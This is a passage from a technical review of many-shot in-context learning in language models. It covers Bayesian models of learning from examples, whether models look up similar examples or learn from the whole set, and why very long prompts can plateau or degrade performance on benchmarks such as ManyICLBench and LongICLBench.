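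Bigelow and colleagues tested their law on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with five personality questionnaires, including one on psychopathy. The examples all gave the answers of a person with the trait in question. They also changed the prior directly through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. Steering with strength m should add a·m to the log odds, whatever the prompt contains. If so, steering towards a trait should move the learning curve to the left without changing its shape, as a higher prior would.

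The law held over a moderate range of steering strengths. For strengths left out of the fitting, its predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, and its predictions of the number of examples at which the trait takes over correlated at 0.97. This is a better test than fitting a single curve because it separates the effect of the prior from that of the examples. But the law failed under very strong steering, and it fits averages over many prompts better than individual ones. Steering had no clear effect on at least one other model. Bigelow and colleagues also chose questionnaires that they expected the model to master within 128 examples.

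### Coin flips

Unlike a questionnaire, coin flips let us calculate how much a model should learn from its examples. If every bias is equally likely beforehand and a coin has landed heads h times in t flips, the exact Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is (1 + h)/(2 + t). After 75 heads in 100 flips, that is 0.745.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) first measured the models' priors by asking for a coin flip in 50 wordings and comparing the probabilities each model gave to "heads" and "tails". Every model gave heads the higher probability. The researchers then stated a bias in the prompt, with sentences such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time". This had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better,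 mainly when the stated bias was 0% or 100%.

Examples worked better than statements. Three flips in the prompt brought the models' probabilities clearly closer to the true bias, and more flips brought them closer still, but even after 100 flips the models had not fully matched it. Model size made little difference within a family ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin halfway through, from 75% heads in the first 50 flips to 25% in the next 50. The models adjusted to the new coin faster than ordinary Bayesian updating would. A version that gives older flips less weight matched their predictions much better. It keeps running counts of heads and tails, and multiplies both by a discount between 0 and 1 before adding each new flip. A discount of 1 weights all flips equally. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 for an instruction-tuned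 Gemma to 0.91 for an instruction-tuned Mistral.

Those numbers imply a very short memory. The original Llama 3.1 8B has a discount of 0.88, so all past flips together never weigh more than about eight recent ones. Its instruction-tuned version has a discount of 0.47, which lowers that limit to less than two. If models forgot at this rate on every task, the thousandth bank query could not have helped on Banking-77, so the discount is unlikely to be a general property of in-context learning. Part of it may come from the experiment, because the coin changed during the test and it makes sense to give recent flips more weight when a coin might change.

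*BayesBench* (2026) repeats the exercise as a conversation, with one flip per turn and a coin that stays the same for 100 flips. Most models moved in the right direction, but smaller ones often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far and gave probabilities near 0 or 1 when the exact answer was far from both. The prompt's instruction to predict the next flip may partly explain these extreme probabilities. The best single guess for a coin with 75% heads is heads every time, so a high probability could reflect that guess rather than a wrong estimate of the coin's bias.

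Whether this counts as Bayesian depends on how strict the test is. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for a property that every Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose a model has seen results from 50 patients and gives the next one a 60% chance of recovery. The model then generates several more patients from its own predictions and predicts again for a new patient. If this is repeated many times, starting from the same 50 patients, the later predictions should still average 60%, because the generated patients contain no new information.

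In three synthetic experiments with models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models' average response held steady over short runs of generated data but drifted over longer ones in some settings. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Gupta and colleagues, who knew of this result, claim only that the models' predictions behave in a broadly Bayesian way. Both findings can be true, since a model's average response to real examples may follow a Bayesian curve while its response to its own output does not. The average response is what matters for predicting the effect of more examples, but the failure that Falck and colleagues found is a serious problem for using a model's probabilities to measure uncertainty.

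### Flipped labels

A model's prior about the meaning of a word like "positive" is much stronger than its weak preference for heads. Researchers test this stronger prior by flipping the labels in the examples, so that every favorable film review is labeled negative and every unfavorable one positive.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models 16 examples per label with the labels flipped, on six tasks, and scored the answers against the original labels. Under this scoring, a model keeps its usual accuracy if it ignores the examples and falls below 50% if it follows them. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and would have scored 9.7% if it had followed the flipped labels perfectly. Smaller models' accuracy barely changed, and the original GPT-3 models never fell clearly below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that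 only large models can override a prior.

Instruction tuning made the prior harder to override. Accuracy fell as low as 31% for Google's PaLM, but did not fall below chance at any size for Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning uses labels with their ordinary meanings, which probably strengthens the prior. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, even though the training data contained none.

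Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed the claim that only large models can learn flipped labels. They measured both probabilities and accuracy at every number of examples that fit in the context window. Models with 7 billion parameters also learned flipped labels better than chance on some tasks. Arbitrary labels such as A and B took more examples to learn than the normal labels but fewer than flipped ones. A Bayesian account predicts this order, because the normal labels have a high prior, the flipped ones a low prior, and A and B no strong prior either way.

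That account fits the models' final level of certainty less well. On flipped labels, their predictions levelled off while still much less certain than on normal labels, and the gap showed no sign of closing. A sentence in the prompt explaining the flip helped at first, but the benefit eventually disappeared. Kossen and colleagues concluded that associations from training have a lasting effect that examples cannot remove.

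They also tested whether order matters. Some prompts had normal labels first and flipped ones second, some had the reverse, and some alternated. After equal numbers of both, the models leaned towards whichever kind had come last. A rule that only counts examples, such as Arora and colleagues' law, can't produce this effect, but the forgetting that Gupta and colleagues found in coin flips would.

Later experiments give conflicting results for small models. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) supports Wei and colleagues, as it found that flipped labels affected larger models more when the prompt held 16 examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1 to 2 billion parameters learned flipped labels, including some models without attention. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025)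 found that prompting alone did very badly when "yes" and "no" were swapped, and that fine-tuning did much better, especially with examples in the prompt.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reaches the most pessimistic conclusion, that the eight models tested, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, cannot learn flipped labels from a few examples. The paper's main measure, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, does not support this conclusion, because it counts answers that match both the original label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both.

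The paper's other results suggest that eight flipped examples brought the model about halfway to following the flipped labels. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.5% on film reviews with eight correct examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones, so 52.6% of its answers followed the flip. A single flipped example had lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on the sentiment tasks. Bigelow and colleagues gave the same model more than eight examples, using sentences from financial news with three labels in a changed order, and report results similar to those on the personality questionnaires.

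A small simulation in *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning* (2024) shows the same progression. With only a few examples, a transformer was less accurate when they contradicted its training than when they matched it, but with 20 examples its accuracy on the contradictory task reached about 87%.

The lasting gap that Kossen and colleagues found still needs explaining. In the Bayesian law, a low prior delays learning but cannot lower the final level, which depends only on P₁. A permanent gap would therefore mean that the models handle the flipped task less well even when it has all the weight, perhaps because they rarely or never saw anything like it in training. Or the curve may still have been rising, but too slowly to notice, as it would with a strong discount on later examples. Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens was too short to distinguish these explanations. A model with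 a million-token window could take thousands of flipped reviews, and if its certainty still stopped short of the level it reaches with normal labels, slow learning would be a much less likely explanation.

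## Looking up similar examples or learning from the whole set

Under the Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues, every example is evidence about the task, whatever question comes next. On that view, a model given 1,000 labelled bank queries uses all of them to infer how the bank sorts its queries. A simpler process, in which the model finds a close match to the question and copies its label, could produce much the same learning curve, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain such a match.

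Statisticians call this second process nearest-neighbour classification, which finds the k examples most similar to the question and picks their most common label. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) uses it as a theoretical model of prompting. With n random examples in the prompt, k is roughly n^(2α/(2α+1)), where α measures how smoothly the label probabilities change between similar inputs. If α is 1, k is about 100 for 1,000 examples and 460 for 10,000, up to a constant factor. The fraction of examples used shrinks as the prompt grows, but accuracy still rises because those examples are closer to the question.

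A learner can instead extract a rule from the whole set. Logistic regression, for instance, fits one set of weights to all the examples and then no longer needs them. Removing the few closest matches should therefore hurt it much less than it hurts a lookup. A lookup, however, has little need for the examples to influence one another. Researchers have tested both predictions.

### Blocking attention between examples

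In an ordinary prompt, each example's tokens attend to everything before them, so the keys and values of the 500th example can reflect the previous 499. If a model builds up a rule as it reads, it could plausibly do so through this attention between examples. Bertsch and colleagues suspected that this attention mattered little, and that the gains came from the question attending to relevant examples. They tested this with an attention mask, which controls which tokens can attend to each other.

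They split the examples, in prompt order, into blocks of b examples. Each example could attend to the earlier text in its own block, the two blocks before it, and the first block in the prompt. The question could still attend to every example. With 500 examples in blocks of 50, an example in the eighth block could attend to blocks 1, 6 and 7 and the earlier part of its own block, but not to blocks 2 to 5. The examples, their order and the model's weights stayed the same.

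The table shows percent accuracy on Banking-77 for the 80,000-token Llama-2 with 500 examples and blocks of 50.

| What an example can attend to, besides its own block | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| All earlier examples (no mask) | 80.0 |
| Nothing else | 18.7 |
| One preceding block | 51.2 |
| The first block | 62.2 |
| The first block and one preceding block | 75.1 |
| The first block and two preceding blocks | 77.5 |

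The first block matters largely regardless of which bank queries it contains. Attention weights add up to one, so a token must attend to something even when no earlier text is relevant, and models tend to use the start of the prompt for this. A mask that hides the start removes a default target that the model relied on throughout training. Part of the fall to 18.7% therefore probably comes from this disruption to attention rather than from the loss of useful information.

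In a longer prompt, the question can normally attend to more examples, and each example can attend to more of the others. The mask separates these two effects. Bertsch and colleagues first varied the block size while keeping the total number of examples fixed, using the 32,000-token Llama-2. On Banking-77, blocks of fewer than 10 examples gave almost zero accuracy, while blocks of 50 reached 95% of the accuracy of full attention. The other data sets needed blocks of a similar size, so each example needs to attend to some others, but a few dozen are enough.

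Bertsch and colleagues then kept the block size fixed and added more blocks. With very small blocks, using several did worse than using one, presumably because examples processed with so little context are less useful for answering the question. With about 10 or more examples per block, adding blocks greatly raised accuracy. They concluded that long prompts help mainly because the model can retrieve from more examples when it answers the question, rather than because it learns a better boundary between the categories.

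Models can look up an answer that is in the prompt. When Bertsch and colleagues included the test questions themselves among 250 examples, the two long-context versions of Llama-2 gave the right label about 98% to 99% of the time. But this doesn't show that models also copy labels from examples that are only similar to the question.

The mask is also less strict than it looks. With blocks of 50, the last example can attend directly to up to 199 others. Information can travel indirectly too, because each layer lets a block pick up what the two blocks before it gathered in the layer below. Four layers are enough to carry information from the second block to the tenth, and Llama-2 7B has 32 layers.

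A more basic problem is that the question can still attend to every example, so the model can combine the examples there. To estimate a coin's bias, it only needs the share of heads, and no flip has to attend to any other flip. Similarly, fitting a straight line by least squares only requires sums with one term per example. The experiment is good evidence against the model building up a rule gradually from one example to the next over long distances, but the model could still compute a rule from all the examples when it reaches the question.

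Another of their results is hard to explain as simple lookup. On Clinic-150 with 1,169 examples, grouping the examples by label cut accuracy by 25.7 points. Every close match was still in the prompt, so a model that judged each example separately should have lost little accuracy. Bertsch and colleagues infer that an example needs others with different labels nearby, which would also help explain why tiny blocks fail.

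Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, raise two objections to the masking experiment. They argue that block attention may have had access to more examples than the full attention it competed with. This does not affect the comparison with a fixed total, where both used the same examples. Their other objection, that the experiment covered only classification, is harder to answer. (Xiao and colleagues later turned the block pattern into a way to save computation, but they also tested it on labelled questions.)

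### Removing the closest examples

Zou and colleagues changed the examples rather than the attention. For each test question, they made one prompt without the 10% of examples most similar to it and another without the 10% least similar. They measured similarity with BM25, a search method that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. If a model relies on close matches, removing them should reduce its performance more than removing the least similar examples.

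Their measure, the sample learning ratio, is

SLR = (1/7) · Σ (score without the least similar / score without the most similar)

with the sum running over seven prompt lengths, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Suppose a model scores 60% without the least similar examples and 50% without the most similar at one length, and 80% and 64% at another. The ratios are 1.2 and 1.25, and their average is 1.225. On a task where the scores are 42% and 41%, the ratio is 1.02, so it makes almost no difference which examples are missing.

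Across six models, the classification tasks had clearly higher ratios than nearly all the other tasks. Mathematics, summarization and most symbolic puzzles had ratios near 1. The exception among the puzzles was naming a shape from its drawing commands, which is a classification task in a different format.

However, removing the closest 10% of examples could easily remove every example of the right label, since an average label in Banking-77 accounts for only 1.3% of the examples. That would also hurt a model that learns a rule from the whole set. Zou and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they replaced the similar examples with very dissimilar ones that had the same labels, and compared the score with that of the original prompt. Classification scores again fell more than scores on the other tasks, whether the similar examples were found with BM25 or with a search tool that compares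 sentences by meaning. With BM25, the drop was smaller than when the examples were removed, which suggests that missing labels had caused some of the original drop.

The control is much stronger evidence that similar examples matter, but it doesn't show which method the model uses. Any flexible learner does worse on a test question when its training data lacks similar examples. A fine-tuned network would probably lose accuracy too, and that wouldn't mean it was looking up examples.

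Zou and colleagues also tried keeping only the closest 10% of examples. On Banking-77 and Clinic-150, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B did almost as well with this tenth as with the full set, and at 64,000 tokens the gap disappeared. A tenth of a 64,000-token prompt is still about 270 bank queries or 360 Clinic-150 requests, estimated from the number of examples they fitted into 128,000 tokens. The result is equally compatible with copying from one near match, a vote among hundreds of examples, or a rule fitted to those closest examples.

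Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, gave the same examples from six data sets to three language models and to nearest-neighbour and logistic regression classifiers, then compared the models' answers with the classifiers'. When the examples were relevant to the question, the models tended to agree with both classifiers, and on average slightly more with nearest neighbours. On film reviews, however, the nearest-neighbour classifier scored 72% with ten examples while the models scored between 90% and 93%, so the models were clearly using knowledge that was not in the prompt.

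This is rather weak support for lookup in many-shot prompts. The largest prompt had 30 examples, and a search tool had already chosen them for their similarity to the question, so most of the lookup was done before the model saw the prompt. Logistic regression was also never given the whole data set, which might have made it a better match.

### When similarity makes no difference

Zou and colleagues used the ratio to sort tasks into two groups. The similar-sample learning group has five tasks: Banking-77, Clinic-150, the 50-label version of TREC, a test of relations between people in dialogue, and the shape-naming task. The all-sample learning group has eleven: five sets of mathematics problems, news summarization, two sets of science questions, word sorting, bracket matching, and finding errors in translations.

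The name "all-sample learning" promises more than the ratio can show. A model that ignored its examples completely would have a ratio of exactly 1. So would a model that only used them to see how to format an answer. BM25 might also miss the kind of similarity that matters, since two mathematics problems can need the same method and share hardly any words. (Better measures of similarity may not help much here: *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that similarity in meaning also fails as a guide to useful examples in reasoning tasks.)

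Zou and colleagues noticed part of this problem and tested it with duplicated examples on Llama 3.1 70B. They started with the examples in a 1,000-token prompt, then lengthened it by either adding new examples or repeating the original ones. Their global context index is the average of 1 − (score with repeats / score with new examples) over six prompt lengths. If the model scores 45% with repeats and 50% with new examples, the value at that length is 0.10. An index of zero means that, on average, new examples helped the model no more than repeats did.

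Two tasks in the all-sample group, word sorting and the harder set of school science questions, had an index of about zero. Zou and colleagues dropped them to form a stricter group of nine, on which scores were all lower with repeated examples than with new ones. The index doesn't show whether new examples helped or repetition did harm. The scores for the nine tasks suggest that the help was modest, since Llama's average rose only from 45.5 at 1,000 tokens to 49.8 at 32,000. A thousand tokens hold two to five of their harder mathematics problems with solutions, so the model reached most of its 32,000-token score with only a handful of examples.

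A third explanation for gains from longer prompts is that some examples help whatever the question, so the model needs neither a close match nor to learn from the whole set. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such examples in *From Few to Many*. They measured Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy with many random subsets of examples, which included reasoning Gemini had written. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted accuracy from the examples present, and ranked the examples by their estimated influence.

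On a task about ambiguous pronouns, fewer than 20 of the top-ranked examples did almost as well as all 42. On shape naming, about ten of the best did at least as well as thirty of the worst. Adding random examples could therefore help by raising the chance of including a few very good ones. Ten well-chosen examples may also cover most of the shapes, so that nearly every question has a near match. This could reconcile the shape-naming result with the high ratio that Zou and colleagues found, even though Wan and colleagues used the same examples for every question.

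The best sign that a large set of examples can teach something general comes from replacing the examples with a summary. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) condenses many examples into written notes that the model uses in their place. On hard reasoning tasks, the notes did about as well as eight examples that a search tool chose for each question, with prompts of similar length. The same notes served every question, so they can't be helping by containing a close match to each one. But a model may extract these lessons only when asked to write them down.

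### What happens inside the model

Experiments on a model's internals could settle more of this, but most use a dozen examples or fewer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters classify sentences under two invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The models do this with attention heads, the separate attention operations that run in parallel in each layer. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence (pleasant or unpleasant) to the position of its label. At the new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare its class with the stored ones and copy the labels that match.

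This lookup is by class rather than by sentence similarity. When Gao and Gao replaced one example's sentence with one from the opposite class, the odds of the right label over the wrong one fell by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with a different sentence from the same class changed the odds by only about 8%. To search by class, a model must first have identified which distinction matters, such as pleasantness, topic or language, and that depends on the task as a whole. So on these prompts, looking up examples and learning from the whole set are parts of one process.

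They also found that each of the upper-layer heads gives the matching examples a roughly fixed total amount of attention. With more matches, each gets a smaller share, so the result is more like an average than a copy of the best match. But the formula Gao and Gao fitted for this attention failed on longer prompts, and they did not study tasks with many classes. Applying it to 1,000 bank queries with 77 labels would be speculative.

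In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) switched off two kinds of attention heads in 12 models to compare their effects. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, while function-vector heads produce a compact encoding of the task. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. This suggests that the models relied more on a summary of the task than on copying, at least for short prompts.

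Copying may become more important as the text gets longer. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), the damage from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off after the early part of a text, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. If the same holds for lists of examples, it would fit the evidence that long prompts for classification work through retrieval. However, the test used ordinary web pages, where copying helps simply because names and phrases repeat.

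The encoding of the task seems to settle early. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning for Robust Measure of LLM Prediction Confidence* (2026) reports that in Llama-2 7B, each new example changed the function vector less as the prompt went from 4 to 10 examples. The same would happen with any average as items were added, so this result doesn't show that the model had learned the task by then and could use later examples only for lookup. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds that the function vector is close to a weighted sum of the individual examples' contributions, with attention giving more weight to the informative ones. A model could compute such a sum when it reaches the question, even under the mask that Bertsch and colleagues used.

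If the examples only identified the task, steering the model with one fixed vector should be able to replace them. Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, compared six vector-based methods with a small change to the model's attention weights, whose effect varies with the input. On 12 classification datasets, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 73.5% with no examples and 78.6% with examples in the prompt. The best vector-based method reached 76.6%, and the weight change reached 80.7%. The influence of the examples therefore seems to depend on the question, as looking up similar examples would require, but the model could reproduce that influence with no examples in the prompt. The comparison slightly favors the weight change, because Woo and colleagues fitted it on additional questions and answers, and it may have learned from those too.

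For longer contexts, the clearest evidence of learning from the whole set comes from an artificial task. In *ICLR* (2025), familiar words stand for points in a network, and the prompt lists the words visited on random walks through it. As the context grew, the model's internal representations of the words suddenly rearranged to match the network. The model must have combined many steps to do this, because no single step reveals the network's shape. When the words already had a strong order, such as the days of the week, the new structure appeared alongside the old one.

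Having such a representation does not guarantee better answers. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could use these networks to predict the next word, and they had difficulty. Their predictions did not improve even at a context length of 1,500, which was more than almost all of the models had needed to form the representation.

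## Where longer prompts stop helping or do harm

To build the benchmark ManyICLBench, Zou and colleagues sorted tasks into similar-sample and all-sample groups. They tested 12 models on prompts that grew from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and most scored worse at 128,000 tokens than at some shorter length. Eleven of the models have open weights and between 3.8 billion and 123 billion parameters, and the twelfth is Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each longer prompt keeps the examples of the shorter one and adds more. Every task has at most 200 test questions, and the researchers ran each test with three random seeds.

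### Scores from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens

In an initial test of 21 tasks, adding examples helped classification the most, and classification improved in every open model. The exception was GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled with emotions, where scores rose and fell without a pattern. Zou and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent labels. People often disagree about which emotion a comment expresses, and more examples can't resolve that disagreement. News summaries improved slowly. Scores on school science questions stayed flat for all the models, and in mathematics only the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families gained much. Translation scores barely changed, although Agarwal and others had found that Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving at translation with more examples.

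The next table covers the five similar-sample tasks, four of which are ordinary classification, and the nine stricter all-sample tasks. Scores are averages from 0 to 100. They mix accuracy with other measures, so they are best compared along a row, within one group.

| Model | Similar-sample, 1k tokens | 32k | 128k | All-sample, 1k tokens | 32k | 128k |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-4 9B | 31.6 | 68.3 | 72.9 | 36.8 | 37.9 | 35.5 |
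| Qwen2 72B | 36.4 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 47.4 | 48.6 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.4 | 74.2 | 72.4 | 58.3 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1 | 70.0 | 65.9 | 31.3 | 35.2 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.8 | 76.6 | 65.6 | 45.5 | 49.8 | 13.9 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 49.2 | 79.5 | 61.9 | 57.1 | 53.3 | 13.1 |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 31.7 | 61.2 | 45.3 | 37.7 | 33.2 | 24.6 |

On the similar-sample tasks, all 12 models improved each time the prompt doubled in length, up to 32,000 tokens. Six peaked at that length, five peaked at 64,000, and only GLM-4 was still improving at 128,000. Some of the declines were trivial (Qwen2 72B lost 0.04 points after its peak), but Mistral Large lost 17.6 points. With 128,000 tokens of examples, it did about as well as it had with 4,000.

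Longer prompts helped much less on the all-sample tasks. No model's best score was more than seven points above its score at 1,000 tokens, and Mistral Large and the three Phi-3 models never scored higher than they did with the shortest prompt. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 11 of the 12 models got worse, with losses ranging from 1.5 points for Gemini to 40 for Mistral Large. Qwen2 72B stayed level, although Zou and colleagues write that all models got worse over this range.

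Llama 3.1 70B still scored 47.7 on these tasks at 64,000 tokens, then lost 34 points when the prompt doubled to 128,000. One problem asked how many different two-topping pizzas can be made from nine toppings. The model gave the right answer, 36, at 16,000 tokens, but at 128,000 it wrote that there are 42 ways to choose the toppings and then doubled that to 84. On other problems it repeated the same line until the answer broke off, and its news summaries ran past the single sentence that the task required. Misreading the examples is unlikely to make a model miscount pairs, so the long prompt seems to have damaged its general ability to reason. This may partly explain why the loss on similar-sample tasks was smaller, since a short label leaves less room for such errors to build up.

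Large models could also do worse with longer prompts. At 128,000 tokens, Mistral Large scored below Phi-3 Mini, the smallest model in the study, on the all-sample tasks. Zou and colleagues ran the open models above 50 billion parameters with weights compressed to lower precision, which could have hurt their scores. But Qwen2 72B was compressed the same way, and its scores held steady. The compressed and full versions of Llama 3.1 70B also followed the same trend on everything except translation.

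### When the examples run out

The study's longest prompts are flawed because Zou and colleagues repeated examples when a task had too few training examples to fill the context window. Past that point, longer prompts contain nothing new, so the curve no longer measures the effect of adding new examples.

Repeated examples can't have mattered much for most tasks. A 128,000-token prompt holds 5,386 bank queries, while Banking-77 has about 10,000 for training. The mathematics sets are also large enough. TREC has 5,500 training questions and the window holds 6,272, so about an eighth of the longest prompt must be repeats. The share would be larger for GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, if the researchers set 200 aside for testing. That would leave at most 248 for a window that holds 314 with their explanations. Zou and colleagues don't say how many symbolic puzzles of each kind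 they had. Those may have run out much earlier, because the window has room for up to 2,660 of the shortest ones.

Repeated examples therefore make the last point on some curves hard to interpret, but they don't explain the collapse of Llama 3.1 70B. The looping answers and wrong sums came from mathematics, which had plenty of fresh examples.

### LongICLBench and the reply to it

The disagreement over longer prompts began with *LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Bertsch and her co-authors discuss. The study tested 15 models on six classification tasks with 28 to 174 labels. Prompts contained one to five rounds of examples, with one example of every label in each round. Banking-77 prompts therefore held 77 to 385 examples, and were at most 14,000 tokens long. Prompts for TacRED, which asks for the relation between two names in a sentence, held 41 to 205 examples.

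The table gives accuracy for Banking-77 and, for TacRED, the F1 score, which counts both wrong and missed relations.

| Model | Banking-77, 77 examples | 231 | 385 | TacRED, 41 examples | 123 | 205 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4-turbo | 73.5 | 82.0 | 84.4 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.2 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 73.6 | 72.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.8 | 82.2 | 70.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 | 82.3 |
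| Claude 3 Opus | 60.0 | 62.2 | 26.0 | 68.7 | 35.4 | 44.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8 | 66.4 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 51.6 | 42.3 |
| Llama-2 7B, 32k | 30.2 | 72.0 | 77.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

On the hardest task, Discovery, a model has to pick which of 174 linking words or phrases joins two sentences. Gemini's score fell from 14% with one round of examples to 2.8% with five, and every other model stayed below 3%. A fine-tuned model scored 87%. Li and colleagues concluded that long in-context learning is still hard for current models.

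Bertsch and colleagues replied that TacRED and Discovery were poor evidence about the effect of prompt length, because adding examples did not help on those data sets even in very short prompts. They found no significant loss in performance on their own data sets with more examples, and noted that both studies saw gains on Banking-77, the only data set the studies share.

The reply holds for Discovery, where almost no model could do the task at any length. It is less convincing for TacRED. GPT-4-turbo and Gemini each gained about ten points from the same prompts on which Mistral 7B lost eleven, so the examples contained useful information that the weaker model failed to use. The agreement on Banking-77 is only partial. Small open models such as Llama-2 improved, but three of the four commercial models lost between 10 and 36 points from the third round to the fifth, more than chance in the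 test questions would explain.

Those three declines are odd because 14,000 tokens is far below the limit of any of these models. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving up to 32,000 tokens on ManyICLBench's similar-sample tasks, which include Banking-77. Something in the set-up may be responsible. *LongICLBench* used one set of examples for all models, and some of its scores look more like the result of models answering in the wrong form than giving wrong answers. Three open models got exactly 0% on Banking-77 at every length, while random guessing among valid labels would get six or seven of the 500 test questions right. On a task about relations between speakers in a television comedy, Claude 3 Opus went from 30.3 with two rounds to exactly zero with five. Bertsch and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing only valid labels. In their tests, which used longer prompts, a Mistral model with the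 same version number scored about 20 points higher on Banking-77.

### Telling a plateau from a decline

Accuracy can level off as examples are added because the model has solved the task, or because further examples repeat what it has already learned. It can fall because the model handles long input badly. These causes are often confused, partly because two can act at once. *Dynamic Demonstrations Controller for In-Context Learning* (2023) suggests that each added example brings information but also makes the prompt less like the texts the model was trained on, and that accuracy rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

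An experiment can measure the two effects separately. Let S(n) be the score with n different examples and S(N) the score with a larger number, N. Let R be the score when the n examples are repeated until the prompt is as long as the one with N. Then

S(N) − S(n) = [S(N) − R] + [R − S(n)]

A model's score can stay flat as examples are added because the longer prompt lowers it as much as the new examples raise it. Suppose a model scores 50 with ten examples, 42 with the same ten repeated to fill 64,000 tokens, and 50 with hundreds of different examples at that length. The first two prompts contain the same information, so the eight-point drop between them measures the effect of length. The last two are equally long, so the eight-point rise measures the value of the new examples. The model would keep that gain if it handled long prompts better.

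Zou and colleagues' test with duplicated examples was almost this experiment. On the harder school science questions, repeats did as well as new examples, and scores also stayed flat as the prompt grew. The new questions must therefore have taught the model almost nothing, and length alone must have done little or no harm. Their test stopped at 64,000 tokens, short of the length at which Llama's scores collapsed.

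Repeated examples can affect the score for reasons other than length. In the Bayesian law of Arora and others, a second copy of an example counts as further evidence, and a model might also respond strangely to seeing the same text forty times. Unrelated text could be used as padding instead. Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context* uses two question-answering tasks that keep the passages needed for the answer the same and add other passages for length. Those tasks test whether a model can find facts, but the same padding would work around a fixed set of solved examples. If repeats and padding both lower the score, length is very probably the cause.

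A zero in the first bracket doesn't by itself show whether the task is solved. A score near the limit set by label errors suggests that it is, but a score well below that limit could mean that the examples leave out what the model needs. On GPQA, for example, new questions helped Llama 3.1 70B no more than repeats did when the examples gave only answers, but they helped more when the examples included written explanations. The answer-only curve was flat because a letter from A to D contains very little information about quantum mechanics. Fine-tuning on the same examples is another check, since a clear gain would mean that they contained something the prompted model had missed.

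Counting how often scores peak before the longest prompt is a poor way to detect harm. According to *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners* (2024), Agarwal and others found that Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with fewer than the largest number of examples on over half of their benchmarks. But if adding examples had no effect and eight prompt lengths were tested, the best score would still come before the longest prompt seven times out of eight by chance. Bertsch and colleagues saw two stronger models level off early on a task with 151 labels, which is also no sign of harm.

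### Causes and remedies

The simplest explanation for a decline is that the model was trained too little on long text. Zou and colleagues note that the long texts used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 averaged about 38,000 tokens, which would be consistent with its good results up to 64,000 tokens and its failure at 128,000. The developers of GLM-4, the only model still improving at the longest prompts, carefully chose the mix of text lengths for that fine-tuning. But the finished models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

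Qwen2 72B was among the steadiest models, even though its developers trained it on sequences of at most 32,000 tokens and then extended its position markers to cover 128,000. Zou and colleagues wonder whether the extension lets the model use more examples or only lets it ignore them without harm. From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, its score on the similar-sample tasks rose by less than a point, while GLM-4's rose by almost five, which makes the second explanation plausible.

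*Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that performance can plateau because transformers use examples less efficiently as prompts grow longer. It compares transformers on artificial tasks with an ideal learner that uses all the evidence. To reach a modest level of performance, which took about 19 examples on average, the transformers needed at most 10% more examples than the ideal learner. This excess grew at higher levels of performance. Prompts with more than 40 examples counted as many-shot in this setting. If the same is true of language models, their performance can level off even when the model is undamaged and the examples still contain plenty to learn.

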